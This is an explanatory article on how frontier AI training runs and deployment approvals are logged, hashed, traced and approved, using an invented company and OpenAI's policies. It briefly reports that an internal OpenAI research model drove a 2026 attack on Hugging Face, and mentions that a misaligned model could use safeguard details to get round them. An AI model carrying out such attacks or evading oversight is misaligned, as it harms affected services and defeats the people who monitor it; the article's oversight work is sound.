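# Logging and auditing of frontier AI training runs and deployment approvals

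## What training and deployment records are, and what they are for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Building one takes many teams months of work. Training and deployment records are the records produced during this work, such as lists of the training data, readings from the computers that did the training, test scores, and the message in which a manager approved the release. They are evidence of who trained a model, who altered it afterwards, who approved its use and where it ran.

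Companies keep such records mainly for their own engineers, who need them to repeat a result or find a fault. Auditors, regulators and accident investigators want them to establish who was responsible for what. Governments have begun to ask for some of them, though much else in this field is still a proposal. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026 in which large developers must register before the start of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This is a step towards the central registries that researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024.

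### The life of one model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring and updating. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. To see what traces these stages leave, suppose that a company called Alder builds a model called Tern.

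Alder's data team starts by gathering text, images and code, removing duplicates and filtering out unwanted material. This work leaves behind the filtering programs, the licences for any data Alder bought and a numbered version of the finished dataset. Someone senior then approves the spending on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from data, because it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An engineer launches the training run, one continuous job that sets or changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that Alder does not lose the whole run in a crash.

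Engineers and legislators measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training. If Alder uses 50,000 chips and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total reaches 10^26 after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The program that assigns machines to jobs stores the number of chips, the training program measures its own speed, and the start and stop times give the duration. Checking Alder's total requires all three figures for the original run and for every later run that adds to it.

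Pretraining leaves Alder with a base model of broad but unrefined ability. Other teams then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers, and alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them. This produces dozens of shorter runs, each starting from an earlier checkpoint, so Tern's ancestry looks like a tree with many abandoned branches. A later reader needs to know which checkpoint and which dataset went into each run. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies these files more reliably than their names, since anyone can copy or rename a file. According to the *message digest* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different hash. NIST's definition also requires an approved hash function to make it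 infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, so two files with matching hashes are for practical purposes identical.

An evaluation team then tests Tern, for instance on whether it can help with a cyberattack, and records the scores. Those scores are evidence only about the checkpoint the team tested. If the fine-tuning team makes a late correction and Alder ships the corrected weights, the shipped model differs from the tested one, and the mismatch may go unnoticed unless someone recorded the hash of the tested file.

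Alder's own staff use Tern before any customer does. This use of a model inside the company that made it is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, so a rule about deployment may already apply at this stage. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that such models are used to do AI research and engineering, generate training data, evaluate other models and maintain core infrastructure. They quote Anthropic's remark that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If Tern generates part of the training data for Alder's next model, that model's record has to refer back to Tern.

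Staff use of a model tends to be recorded in less detail than customer use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that customers reach a model through metered and logged channels with limited permissions, whereas employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, change its tools or have several copies work together. Some models are only ever used by staff. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing an internal research model that only a few employees used and that the company never meant for the public. OpenAI named this model as the main driver of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

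Public release requires a deployment approval, a recorded decision that specifies which version may be used, by whom, and under what conditions. At Alder, a committee meets and its chair signs the decision with a digital signature, a code computed from the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify where the document came from and that nobody has altered it since. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature gives no confidentiality, so anyone who holds the document can still read it. The signature identifies a key rather than the person using it, so it will still verify if the chair lends the key to an assistant. If the committee lets the team skip a test, it should record a waiver, which is a permission, limited in time or scope, to depart from a normal requirement.

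Product engineers now combine Tern with a chat interface, a content filter and web search. From here on, "Tern" means the weights plus a set of configuration files, and a change to either can change what users get. After release, engineers continue to edit the standing instructions, tighten the filter and fine-tune the weights on newer material. They test the new version on a twentieth of users and withdraw it if it performs badly. During such a trial, two versions run under one product name. A bank that rents access to Tern may also fine-tune a variant for its own customers, and much of that variant's history will be in the bank's records, which Alder cannot see.

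### Logs, audit trails, registries and published reports

The documents in this story fall into four kinds, which people often confuse because all of them go by the name of "records".

| | Who writes it | Who reads it | Whether it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Mostly machines, automatically | Engineers | Often yes: an administrator can usually edit or delete it unless the company has protected it |
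| Audit trail | Machines for technical events, named people for decisions | Internal reviewers, auditors, investigators | By adding entries only; an altered entry is detectable |
| Registry | Developers file the entries; usually a government office keeps them | The office, and whomever the law admits | Yes, as developers file updates and the office amends entries |
| Published report | The developer's staff, usually for each release | Anyone | The developer can revise or replace it |

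NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed a system and what they did. In computer security, "audit trail" sometimes means only this, but NIST's *audit trail* entry also gives a stricter sense, a record sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from inception to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies this stricter sense to AI and adds human decisions. It places approvals, waivers and written attestations (statements signed by a person that something is true, such as that an evaluation was completed) in the same time-ordered, tamper-evident list as the technical events, and proposes a common format for all entries. For Tern, the log would show that a new version went live at 14:02, and the audit trail would also show who had agreed to it, on what evidence,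 and whether they agreed before or after it went live.

Published reports serve a different reader, such as a buyer deciding whether a model suits a task. The best known is the model card, which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes as a short, readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card does the same for the whole product, including its filters and tools. Both are weak historical records. Ojewale and colleagues call them curated, static summaries of one release, which staff often compile by hand from internal notes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that public documentation was scattered across white papers, code repositories, model cards and blog posts, that version numbers were improvised or missing, and that documents were often not revised when the model changed. Someone who reads Tern's system card a year after release may be reading about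 weights that Alder has since replaced.

Some documents don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to filling in a standard form about each model, keeping it for at least ten years and showing it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note. These documents are written for regulators, and their accuracy depends on the underlying logs and audit trails.

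### What the records should settle

Anyone who has to examine a model's past needs to know who trained it, what data and earlier model they used, who approved its use, which version was running on a given day, and whether any runs went unrecorded.

This information can be hard to gather, as a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues suggests. A bank fine-tunes a model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant steered him to a product that the bank's own underwriters then judged unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version answered him, which instructions and settings were active, which group of users had access at the time, who had approved all this, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, they write, the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and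 email threads.

An experiment tracker saves the settings and scores of each training run so that engineers can compare them. It was not built to show who authorised the run. The authorisation may be in a ticket (a request from one team to another in a task system) or in an email that says "fine, go ahead" without naming a version. The tools may use different names for the same model, and when somebody leaves the company, the knowledge of which ticket refers to which checkpoint may be lost. A reviewer can often collect all the records and still be unable to put them in order, and so cannot tell whether an approval came before a launch or was added afterwards to make it look authorised.

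Records also disappear. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, took public comments on AI accountability. In *AI System Documentation* (2024), it agreed that developers should keep documentation for as long as a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. Commenters suggested periods ranging from three years to at least seven.

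It is hard to tell how common the disorder is at frontier developers. The bank is a hypothetical case, and Ojewale and colleagues offer no survey. Outsiders have mostly indirect evidence about the leading companies. Willison (2026), a programmer who assembled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the Hugging Face attack, could not tell from the talk whether the run that started the incident was a training run or an evaluation. By his account, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that they already had been because of the attack. A short talk reveals little about a company's internal records, and OpenAI's engineers may know what kind of run it was.

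The question about unrecorded runs is harder than the others because better record-keeping does not answer it. Even if Alder's audit trail for Tern is complete, honest and well protected, it contains nothing about a run that an employee started on spare machines and never entered. Ojewale and colleagues note that an auditor who verifies their trail learns only that the timeline is complete relative to the stored log. Evidence about whether the log covers everything that happened has to come from elsewhere, such as chip use, electricity use or financial accounts.

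### Two tensions

Developers write most of the record, and it may later be used as evidence against them. A waiver that seemed reasonable when a manager signed it in a hurry looks damning after an accident. Charnock and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem: a company that discloses how little its staff supervise an internal model may attract attention from the press or a regulator. These risks give people a reason to write vaguely, settle things by telephone, or hand over less than they have. However, Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit, and a complete record protects engineers who were careful. Even when both sides act in good faith, an outside investigator starts from what the company supplies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using transcripts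 that OpenAI provided. An earlier METR report noted that the set was incomplete, and METR received a fuller one in mid-August.

An obvious remedy is to link the records and give copies to someone other than the developer. Outside copies would make it harder for Alder to rewrite Tern's history, but each one could also be stolen or misused. A single searchable history connecting data, weights, safeguards, approvals and people would help a thief as well as an investigator. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release, and that details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get round them. They would publish only summaries and send the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. This keeps the details from the general public,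 but several organisations then hold them, each with its own staff and security. Ojewale and colleagues also worry that whoever controls the logs could use them to monitor workers or users.

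## What a record of a training or fine-tuning run contains

At least three systems hold records of Tern's training: the scheduler that assigned the machines, the training program, and the system in which a manager approved the spending. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that collects events from all these systems in one list and links them through shared identifiers.

### The audit-trail design

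The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to their existing tools. When the training program saves a checkpoint, its emitter writes an entry about it. People add approvals and waivers by answering a few questions on the command line. The store layer keeps the entries in order and gives each one a hash that depends on the entry before it, so that later alterations are detectable. The use layer is a set of programs for reading the entries. An auditor can use them to check the hashes, extract everything about one model between two dates, and export the result.

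Every entry has the same core fields: an event number, a time, the system that produced the entry, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, the hashes of the entry and the one before it, and an optional digital signature. An industry can add a profile that requires more fields.

The core has no field for the training run or for the model the run started from. Companies can put both in the free-form details, but each would enter them in its own way, so a program that compares records from several companies could not rely on finding them. This hardly matters to a bank that fine-tunes one model once, but Alder, which started dozens of runs to develop Tern and abandoned many of them, would need both fields.

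Ojewale and colleagues list training events such as the start of fine-tuning, the end of an epoch (one full pass through the training data), an evaluation, the saving of a checkpoint and the registration of a finished file. The emitter attaches the versions of the code and dataset, the settings, the latest scores and a checksum of the model. A separate event registers each dataset with its origin, its number of rows and a summary of how the team processed it.

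Ojewale and colleagues have also published a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept for ordinary fine-tuning. An engineer using Hugging Face's standard training program adds a few lines to her script, and the library writes each event as one line of a text file. The researchers call the added effort modest but publish no measurements of it. They did not try the library on a frontier run, where thousands of machines would produce entries at once, and they leave coordinating entries from many sources to future work.

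### What a frontier run adds

Pretraining needs a fuller record than fine-tuning. Ojewale and colleagues ask for the source, collection method and licence of each part of the training data, the rules for removing duplicates and unwanted material, settings detailed enough to repeat the run, and the approval to begin large-scale training. They mention OLMo, an open model whose developers published much of this information in a report, as a case where it only needs to be put into a structured form. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence that a company's own auditors would want, including the volume of data that each filter removed, snapshots of the weights at set points, and the history of changes to the training code, which an auditor could check for unauthorised changes.

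The record also needs an entry for each restart, with the checkpoint from which the run resumed and whatever the engineers changed. In any long run on tens of thousands of chips, some chips fail, and the engineers then restart from the last checkpoint. They may use the pause to correct the code, lower the learning rate or skip a stretch of data that was making the training unstable. If the record contains only the code version from the first day, nobody can repeat the run from it.

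An invented record of Tern's pretraining might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Identifier of the exact code and settings file, updated at every restart | Version-control system |
| Data version | Hash of the dataset, and the order in which the run read it | Data team |
| Cluster | Site, chip type, 50,000 chips, number format used in the calculations | Scheduler |
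| Start and stop | 2 March, 09:10, to 25 April, 13:10 | Scheduler |
| Restarts | Time, cause, checkpoint used and changes made, for each | Training program and engineers' notes |
| Checkpoints | Hash, training step and storage location of each copy kept | Training program |
| Responsible people | The engineer who launched the run, and the manager who answers for it | Login records and staff directory |
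| Approval to begin | Who approved the run, when, and up to what budget of chip time | Approval system |

Any company that can complete such a run will have most of these items, because its engineers need them to recover from a crash. The last two rows are more likely to be missing or vague. The scheduler may show only a shared team account as the user, and the approval may cover "the spring training programme" without naming a run. If an AI agent launched the job, the record should name both the agent and the person who gave it permission.

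It is mostly unknown how close the leading developers are to having such a record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (version of 19 October 2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. The company wants to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The target suggests that its records were not yet complete and in one place that autumn.

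### What logging costs

Two small experiments measured the overhead of logging. In *AuditableLLM* (2025), researchers at the University of Technology Sydney fine-tuned a model with one billion weights to predict film ratings. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, typically under 1% of the total. After every training step, the software hashed the change to the additional weights and wrote a log entry. A thousand steps took 63.0 seconds with logging and 59.6 without, a slowdown of 5.7%. Each entry was about 611 bytes. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 55.39% without logging to 55.24% with it.

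The storage figure carries over well to larger models because an entry stays short whatever the size of the model, and a million entries would fill about 0.6 gigabytes. The slowdown figure does not carry over, because computing the hashes accounted for 97% of the added time, and this work grows with the number of weights that change. The experiment also ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the work was not divided between machines. Suppose Tern has 2 trillion weights and Alder stores each in two bytes. One copy then occupies 4 terabytes, and a processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second needs more than an hour to hash it. Alder would therefore not hash the whole model after every step, but it could hash only the checkpoints it keeps and divide that work among the machines that hold the pieces. It would then have no fingerprint for the steps in between.

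In the other experiment, the service that runs the training also writes the record, so an engineer can't leave out an inconvenient dataset. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform to which an engineer submits a dataset, a base model and settings. The platform hashes the inputs, trains the model in a locked-down environment, hashes the outputs and signs the result. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Engineers can't run their own code, however, because the prototype accepts only a few approved workflows for simple classification and prediction tasks. Few frontier teams would accept this restriction, since they rewrite their training code constantly. If Alder ran such a platform itself, its managers could use it to check on their engineers, but outsiders would still have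 to rely on Alder.

### Lineage by parent hash

If a model took dozens of runs to make, the record of a single run is of limited use. The records can be linked if each one contains the hash of the weights the run started from (the "parent" weights) and the hash of the weights it produced.

Suppose Tern's pretrained weights have a hash beginning 5c1e. The record of the first fine-tuning run lists 5c1e as the parent and 90ab as the output, and the record of the next run lists 90ab as the parent. An investigator can hash the weights on Alder's servers, find the run that produced them, and trace the parents back to the run that started from random numbers. If a record is missing, she learns which model has no record of the run that produced it. Alder can also compare the hashes of the model it tested and the model it deployed, a check that Gomez and colleagues recommend to auditors.

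Engineers often convert finished weights to a smaller number format so that the model costs less to run. The conversion changes the hash without any training, so it needs to be recorded too. A matching hash identifies a file but does not prove where it came from. Alder could enter the hash of any model as the parent, and disproving a false entry would take evidence about the training itself. *AuditableLLM* explicitly excludes the case where a developer trains a model elsewhere and then invents a complete and consistent history for it.

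Governments have developed similar fields through their work on cybersecurity. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program so that users can check it when someone discovers a flaw in one of them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate, published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain for an AI system. For each model, the list includes a version, a timestamp, a hash of the weights or model file, and the producers, since different companies may have done the pretraining and the fine-tuning. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the list also covers the provenance and sensitivity of datasets, and it supplements the ordinary software inventory.

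The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts lineage in the model's general description, along with its capabilities and limitations, rather than in its own field. A company could therefore satisfy the guideline with a phrase such as "fine-tuned from Tern", which a program cannot trace to a particular file. The inventory also describes components and has no place to record who approved a run, so it could supply information for an audit trail but not replace one.

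Research prototypes specify the files more exactly. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that requires a hash of the model file, a structured reference to the training data and a hash of the software environment. The paper tests the format in a simulated secure research facility with a small model that predicts cancer outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about language models. It also cites studies in which different tools produced different inventories for the same software. If the same happens with AI systems, an investigator who finds a mismatch between two inventories would have to rule out the tools as the cause before suspecting the developer. In Vandendriessche and colleagues' platform, the hash of one job's output can reappear as that of the next job's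 base model, but they leave the automatic linking of records into a full lineage to future work.

### Where the lineage breaks

Tern's history is easiest to follow when Alder does all the training. When the bank fine-tunes Tern through an API, the interface customers' programs use to reach the model, it uploads examples and Alder's machines carry out the training. Alder then has the hashes of the parent and output models, while the bank knows where the examples came from and who approved their use. *AuditableLLM* proposes that the developer record a permanent identifier for the customer and a hash of what the customer submitted, preferably with the customer's signature, so that neither side can later deny the request. Ojewale and colleagues would let the two companies exchange signed references to each other's entries, with hashes and version numbers but without the underlying data. These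 methods would connect the two companies' records if both companies used them. The bank also needs Alder to tell it exactly which version it fine-tuned, not only the product name.

If Alder published Tern's weights, it would lose even this half of the record, because anyone with suitable hardware could fine-tune a copy without Alder knowing. A conscientious user could put Tern's hash in her own record. But a single training step changes the hash entirely, so an investigator who finds an unlabelled derivative cannot identify its parent by looking up the hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks only for "known" derivatives. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe one tool, ALOHA, that is meant to fill this gap afterwards by compiling inventories for models on Hugging Face from the information their creators uploaded. It does not observe the training, so it cannot detect a substituted model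 or a step that the creator left out.

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without copying weights. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The student may start from random numbers or from an unrelated model, so its parent hash won't identify the teacher. The connection can only appear in the dataset record, which should name the model that wrote the answers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group counts models used for distillation as part of lineage. But a company that collected the answers in violation of the teacher's terms of use would be unlikely to disclose it, and the teacher's developer would have only its customer logs as evidence.

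In model merging, an engineer combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. The result has two or more parents, so a record with room for only one parent can't describe it correctly. Merging may also involve no training, in which case the logging code in a training program would produce no entries. Unless the company also records merges, the new model would appear in the files with no record of how it was made.

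In continual reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts tasks, a scoring program or a second model rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights, perhaps for months. The model produces its training material as it goes, so there may be no finished dataset to hash beforehand. Ojewale and colleagues ask for records of human feedback and of the reward models (models trained to score answers) that developers build from it. For Tern, Alder would also have to record the version of each task and scoring program, since a small change in scoring can alter what the model learns. It would also have to decide when the changing weights become a new model. One workable rule would be to hash the weights at fixed intervals and whenever a copy goes to an evaluation team or into use.

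### Counting the computation

The parent hashes also settle which runs to add together when someone asks how much computation went into a model. The standard estimate for one run is

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the formula counts every token the run processes. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per weight for each token. Working out how to change the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, or four.

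Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models the formula uses the number of active parameters. Suppose that 400 billion of Tern's 2 trillion parameters are active and that its pretraining covers 35 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times too high, so the record should contain both parameter counts, clearly labeled.

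Pretraining alone takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in New York's law. If Alder later fine-tunes the model using another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If two teams keep separate records and nobody adds up the totals, the company can miss that it has crossed the threshold even when each record is accurate.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, as in the earlier 58-day example. A chip's useful speed is its maximum speed multiplied by utilisation, the fraction of that maximum achieved during the run. In the invented record above, Tern's pretraining used 50,000 chips for 1,300 hours, or 65 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have done at most 2.34 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The formula's 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to an average utilisation of about 36%.

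Suppose, though, that the training program displayed 40% utilisation whenever it was running. An auditor who applied this to all 65 million chip-hours would get 9.4 × 10^25 operations, about 11% more than the formula gives. The gap could be harmless, since 133 hours of waiting and restarting would account for it, but she would need the restart entries to confirm this. A count from chip-hours also depends on the utilisation figure used, and assuming 45% would put pretraining alone above 10^26.

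The two methods also count slightly different things. After a crash, the chips repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, but the formula usually counts those tokens only once. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, which adds operations that the 6 leaves out. The chip's maximum speed depends on the number format, so the format belongs in the record. Training programs commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the formula's estimate of operations by the maximum, so a count based on that figure will agree with the formula even if the token count is wrong. A cross-check needs an independent measurement, such as readings from counters on the chips.

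The formula fits reinforcement learning even less well, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts rather than learning from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, instead of the six needed to train on one. Tern's later stage might generate 16 trillion tokens, using 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, and train on 3 trillion of them, using a further 0.72 × 10^25. These add up to the 2 × 10^25 above. If Alder counted only the tokens it trained on, its total would be 9.1 × 10^25, again below the threshold. Separate entries for tokens generated and tokens trained on would let a regulator apply either way of counting.

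## How the decision to deploy is made and recorded

A complete training record identifies Tern's final weights, but permission to use them comes from the deployment approval. The approval consists mostly of human judgements, which a program can log only if somebody writes them down.

### The parts of an approval record

In Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, entries for approvals, waivers and written attestations contain much the same information. Each entry names the decision's owner, gives the reasons or the attested statement, identifies the models and deployments covered, lists any restrictions, and refers to supporting documents.

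Alder's approval of Tern might look like this. The system prompt in the first row is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Weights with hash c7d2, system prompt 14, content filter 6 |
| Evidence | Cyberattack and biology evaluations of c7d2, 28 May; filter test, 30 May |
| Decision-maker | Chair of the release committee, signed 3 June |
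| Reasons | Scores below the company's limit for help with cyberattacks; filter blocked 98% of test requests |
| Dissent | One member of seven wanted two more weeks of tests on long tasks |
| Permitted scope | 5,000 business customers; web search allowed, running code not allowed |
| Conditions | Weekly report on blocked requests; the head of security may withdraw the model |
| Waiver | Outside test of the filter postponed to 1 July; head of security accepts the risk until then |
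| Expiry | 3 December |

The evidence row and the version row must give the same hash, or the committee has approved a model that nobody tested. The waiver has its own owner and end date, but Alder also needs a rule for what happens on 2 July if the outside test has not taken place, because otherwise Tern will keep running. A signed attestation from the head of evaluations that the tests were complete would help distinguish a bad decision by the chair from a sensible one based on a false statement.

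Ojewale and colleagues do not list dissent among their fields. If the record omits dissent, a six-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. If Tern later fails on a long task, the recorded dissent shows that the committee knew of the concern and gives investigators a reason to ask how the committee responded. The member who objected should write the entry, because a chair who summarises an objection may soften it.

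An approval needs an expiry date because the evidence for it can become outdated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks of severe harm, treats a single round of capability testing as only a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Tern's weights, even if unchanged, might score higher in December than they did in May.

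### A gate that checks the hash

Alder could make the software that starts the model require the approval first. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule for high-risk uses that an approval must precede any completed deployment. An auditor can apply this rule to old log entries to find unauthorised releases, while a program that applies it before launch can prevent them.

Suppose Alder's program computes the hash of the weights it is about to load and looks for a signed approval with the same hash. It then checks that the approval has not expired or been withdrawn. If any check fails, the program refuses to start the model and logs the refusal.

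On 10 June an engineer uses a short fine-tuning run to fix a fault in how Tern formats tables. The new weights have the hash e04f, so the program rejects them. The engineer has to go back to the committee, which must decide whether the tests of c7d2 are good enough evidence about e04f.

The following week, the product team rewrites the system prompt to make Tern more willing to answer security questions. It also switches off the content filter for a large customer, lets Tern run code, and opens the service to two million subscribers. The program allows these changes because the weights are still c7d2, but any of them could matter more than the formatting fix.

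Ojewale and colleagues would treat prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned items, like weights. Alder could list the hashes of these files in one document and have the committee approve that document's hash. The program would then block the new prompt and detect the missing filter. It would not detect the wider user group, because customer access depends on account settings that can change while the model is running, so Alder would need a second check in the system that grants access. The hashes would also not reveal an update to an outside search service, because a supplier could make one without changing any file at Alder.

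Stricter checks produce more refusals. If the product team edits the prompt several times a day, the committee will either delay everyone or start approving edits without reading them. Alder could approve some changes in advance, such as wording edits that pass a fixed set of tests, and record which rule covered each edit.

Emergencies need a separate procedure. Suppose the filter starts letting dangerous requests through at two in the morning, and a corrected filter is ready but the committee is asleep. Without an override in the program, Alder must either keep the faulty filter or shut Tern down. An override could require two people on call and a written reason, and end automatically after 24 hours, by which time the committee must confirm or reverse it. The program itself should log the override. If the engineers instead start Tern by hand on a machine without the program, no refusal or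 override will be recorded, and an investigator would have to compare the models running with the list of approvals.

OpenAI's policy contains a less mechanical version of these controls. For models that reach its High level of capability, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems before deployment, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. The company must assess a model again if it changes the conditions of use so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for example by releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, but this depends on someone noticing that the change is that large.

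### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release decision begins with automated tests, whose results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached the High threshold or the more serious Critical one. If it has, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI noted in 2025 that the two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

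The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisers therefore can't stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses their chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership may also decide without the group, which in the policy's words has no ability to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and its ability to do so depends on how much it is told and how soon. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the policy. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold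 highly sensitive information.

The policy refers to these people by role. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article published the same day as the policy, pointed out that the policy did not name the group's members. The people in a role can change quickly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Whichever account is right, an approval that cites "the Preparedness team" is less useful a year later than one that names the people who ran the tests.

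OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework does not require a record of disagreement within the group or of why leadership rejected a recommendation. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI (2026) announced this framework in May and described it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties in California and the EU.

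The two documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A risk can therefore be too small for the Preparedness Framework but still count under the newer document, so an approval should state which definition the decision-maker applied.

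Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Releases can be delayed, so an auditor would want to know when OpenAI relied on the second exception and whether it released the new model.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish a shorter account that covers the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so readers may be unable to tell whether the chief executive followed it.

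### Use inside the company

Internal use of a model can begin gradually, without the set date of a public launch. For example, an engineer might try a checkpoint to investigate a fault, colleagues might ask for access, and somebody might then make it the default model for the company's coding agents. A month later, hundreds of people could depend on a model that no committee has discussed. Alder could avoid this by requiring an approval the first time a checkpoint receives tools, company passwords or internet access, whether or not the company plans to release it.

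OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers part of this period. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intend, before "large-scale internal deployment", though the framework gives no number for "large-scale". The framework also covers significant agents that only staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier. Models with Critical capability need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

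In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI disclosed that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. An approval based on the old evaluations could have been honest and complete but still wrong, so the record should also name someone who can withdraw the model quickly. To judge how quickly OpenAI reacted, an auditor would compare the times of the first failure, the first report of it and the pause.

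The July attack on Hugging Face led to many more internal decisions of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped models in its research clusters from working on jobs that could run code or use internet tools. Staff then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes. Each decision was in effect a small deployment approval, and a useful record would include the model, the job, the required isolation and the person who cleared the job.

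OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping jobs when its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, a job is supposed to stop unless someone can justify continuing it, whereas an ordinary approval lets a model run until someone objects. The record should therefore show who dismissed an alarm and on what grounds.

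### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publicly released Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level, 27 days after warning about it. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

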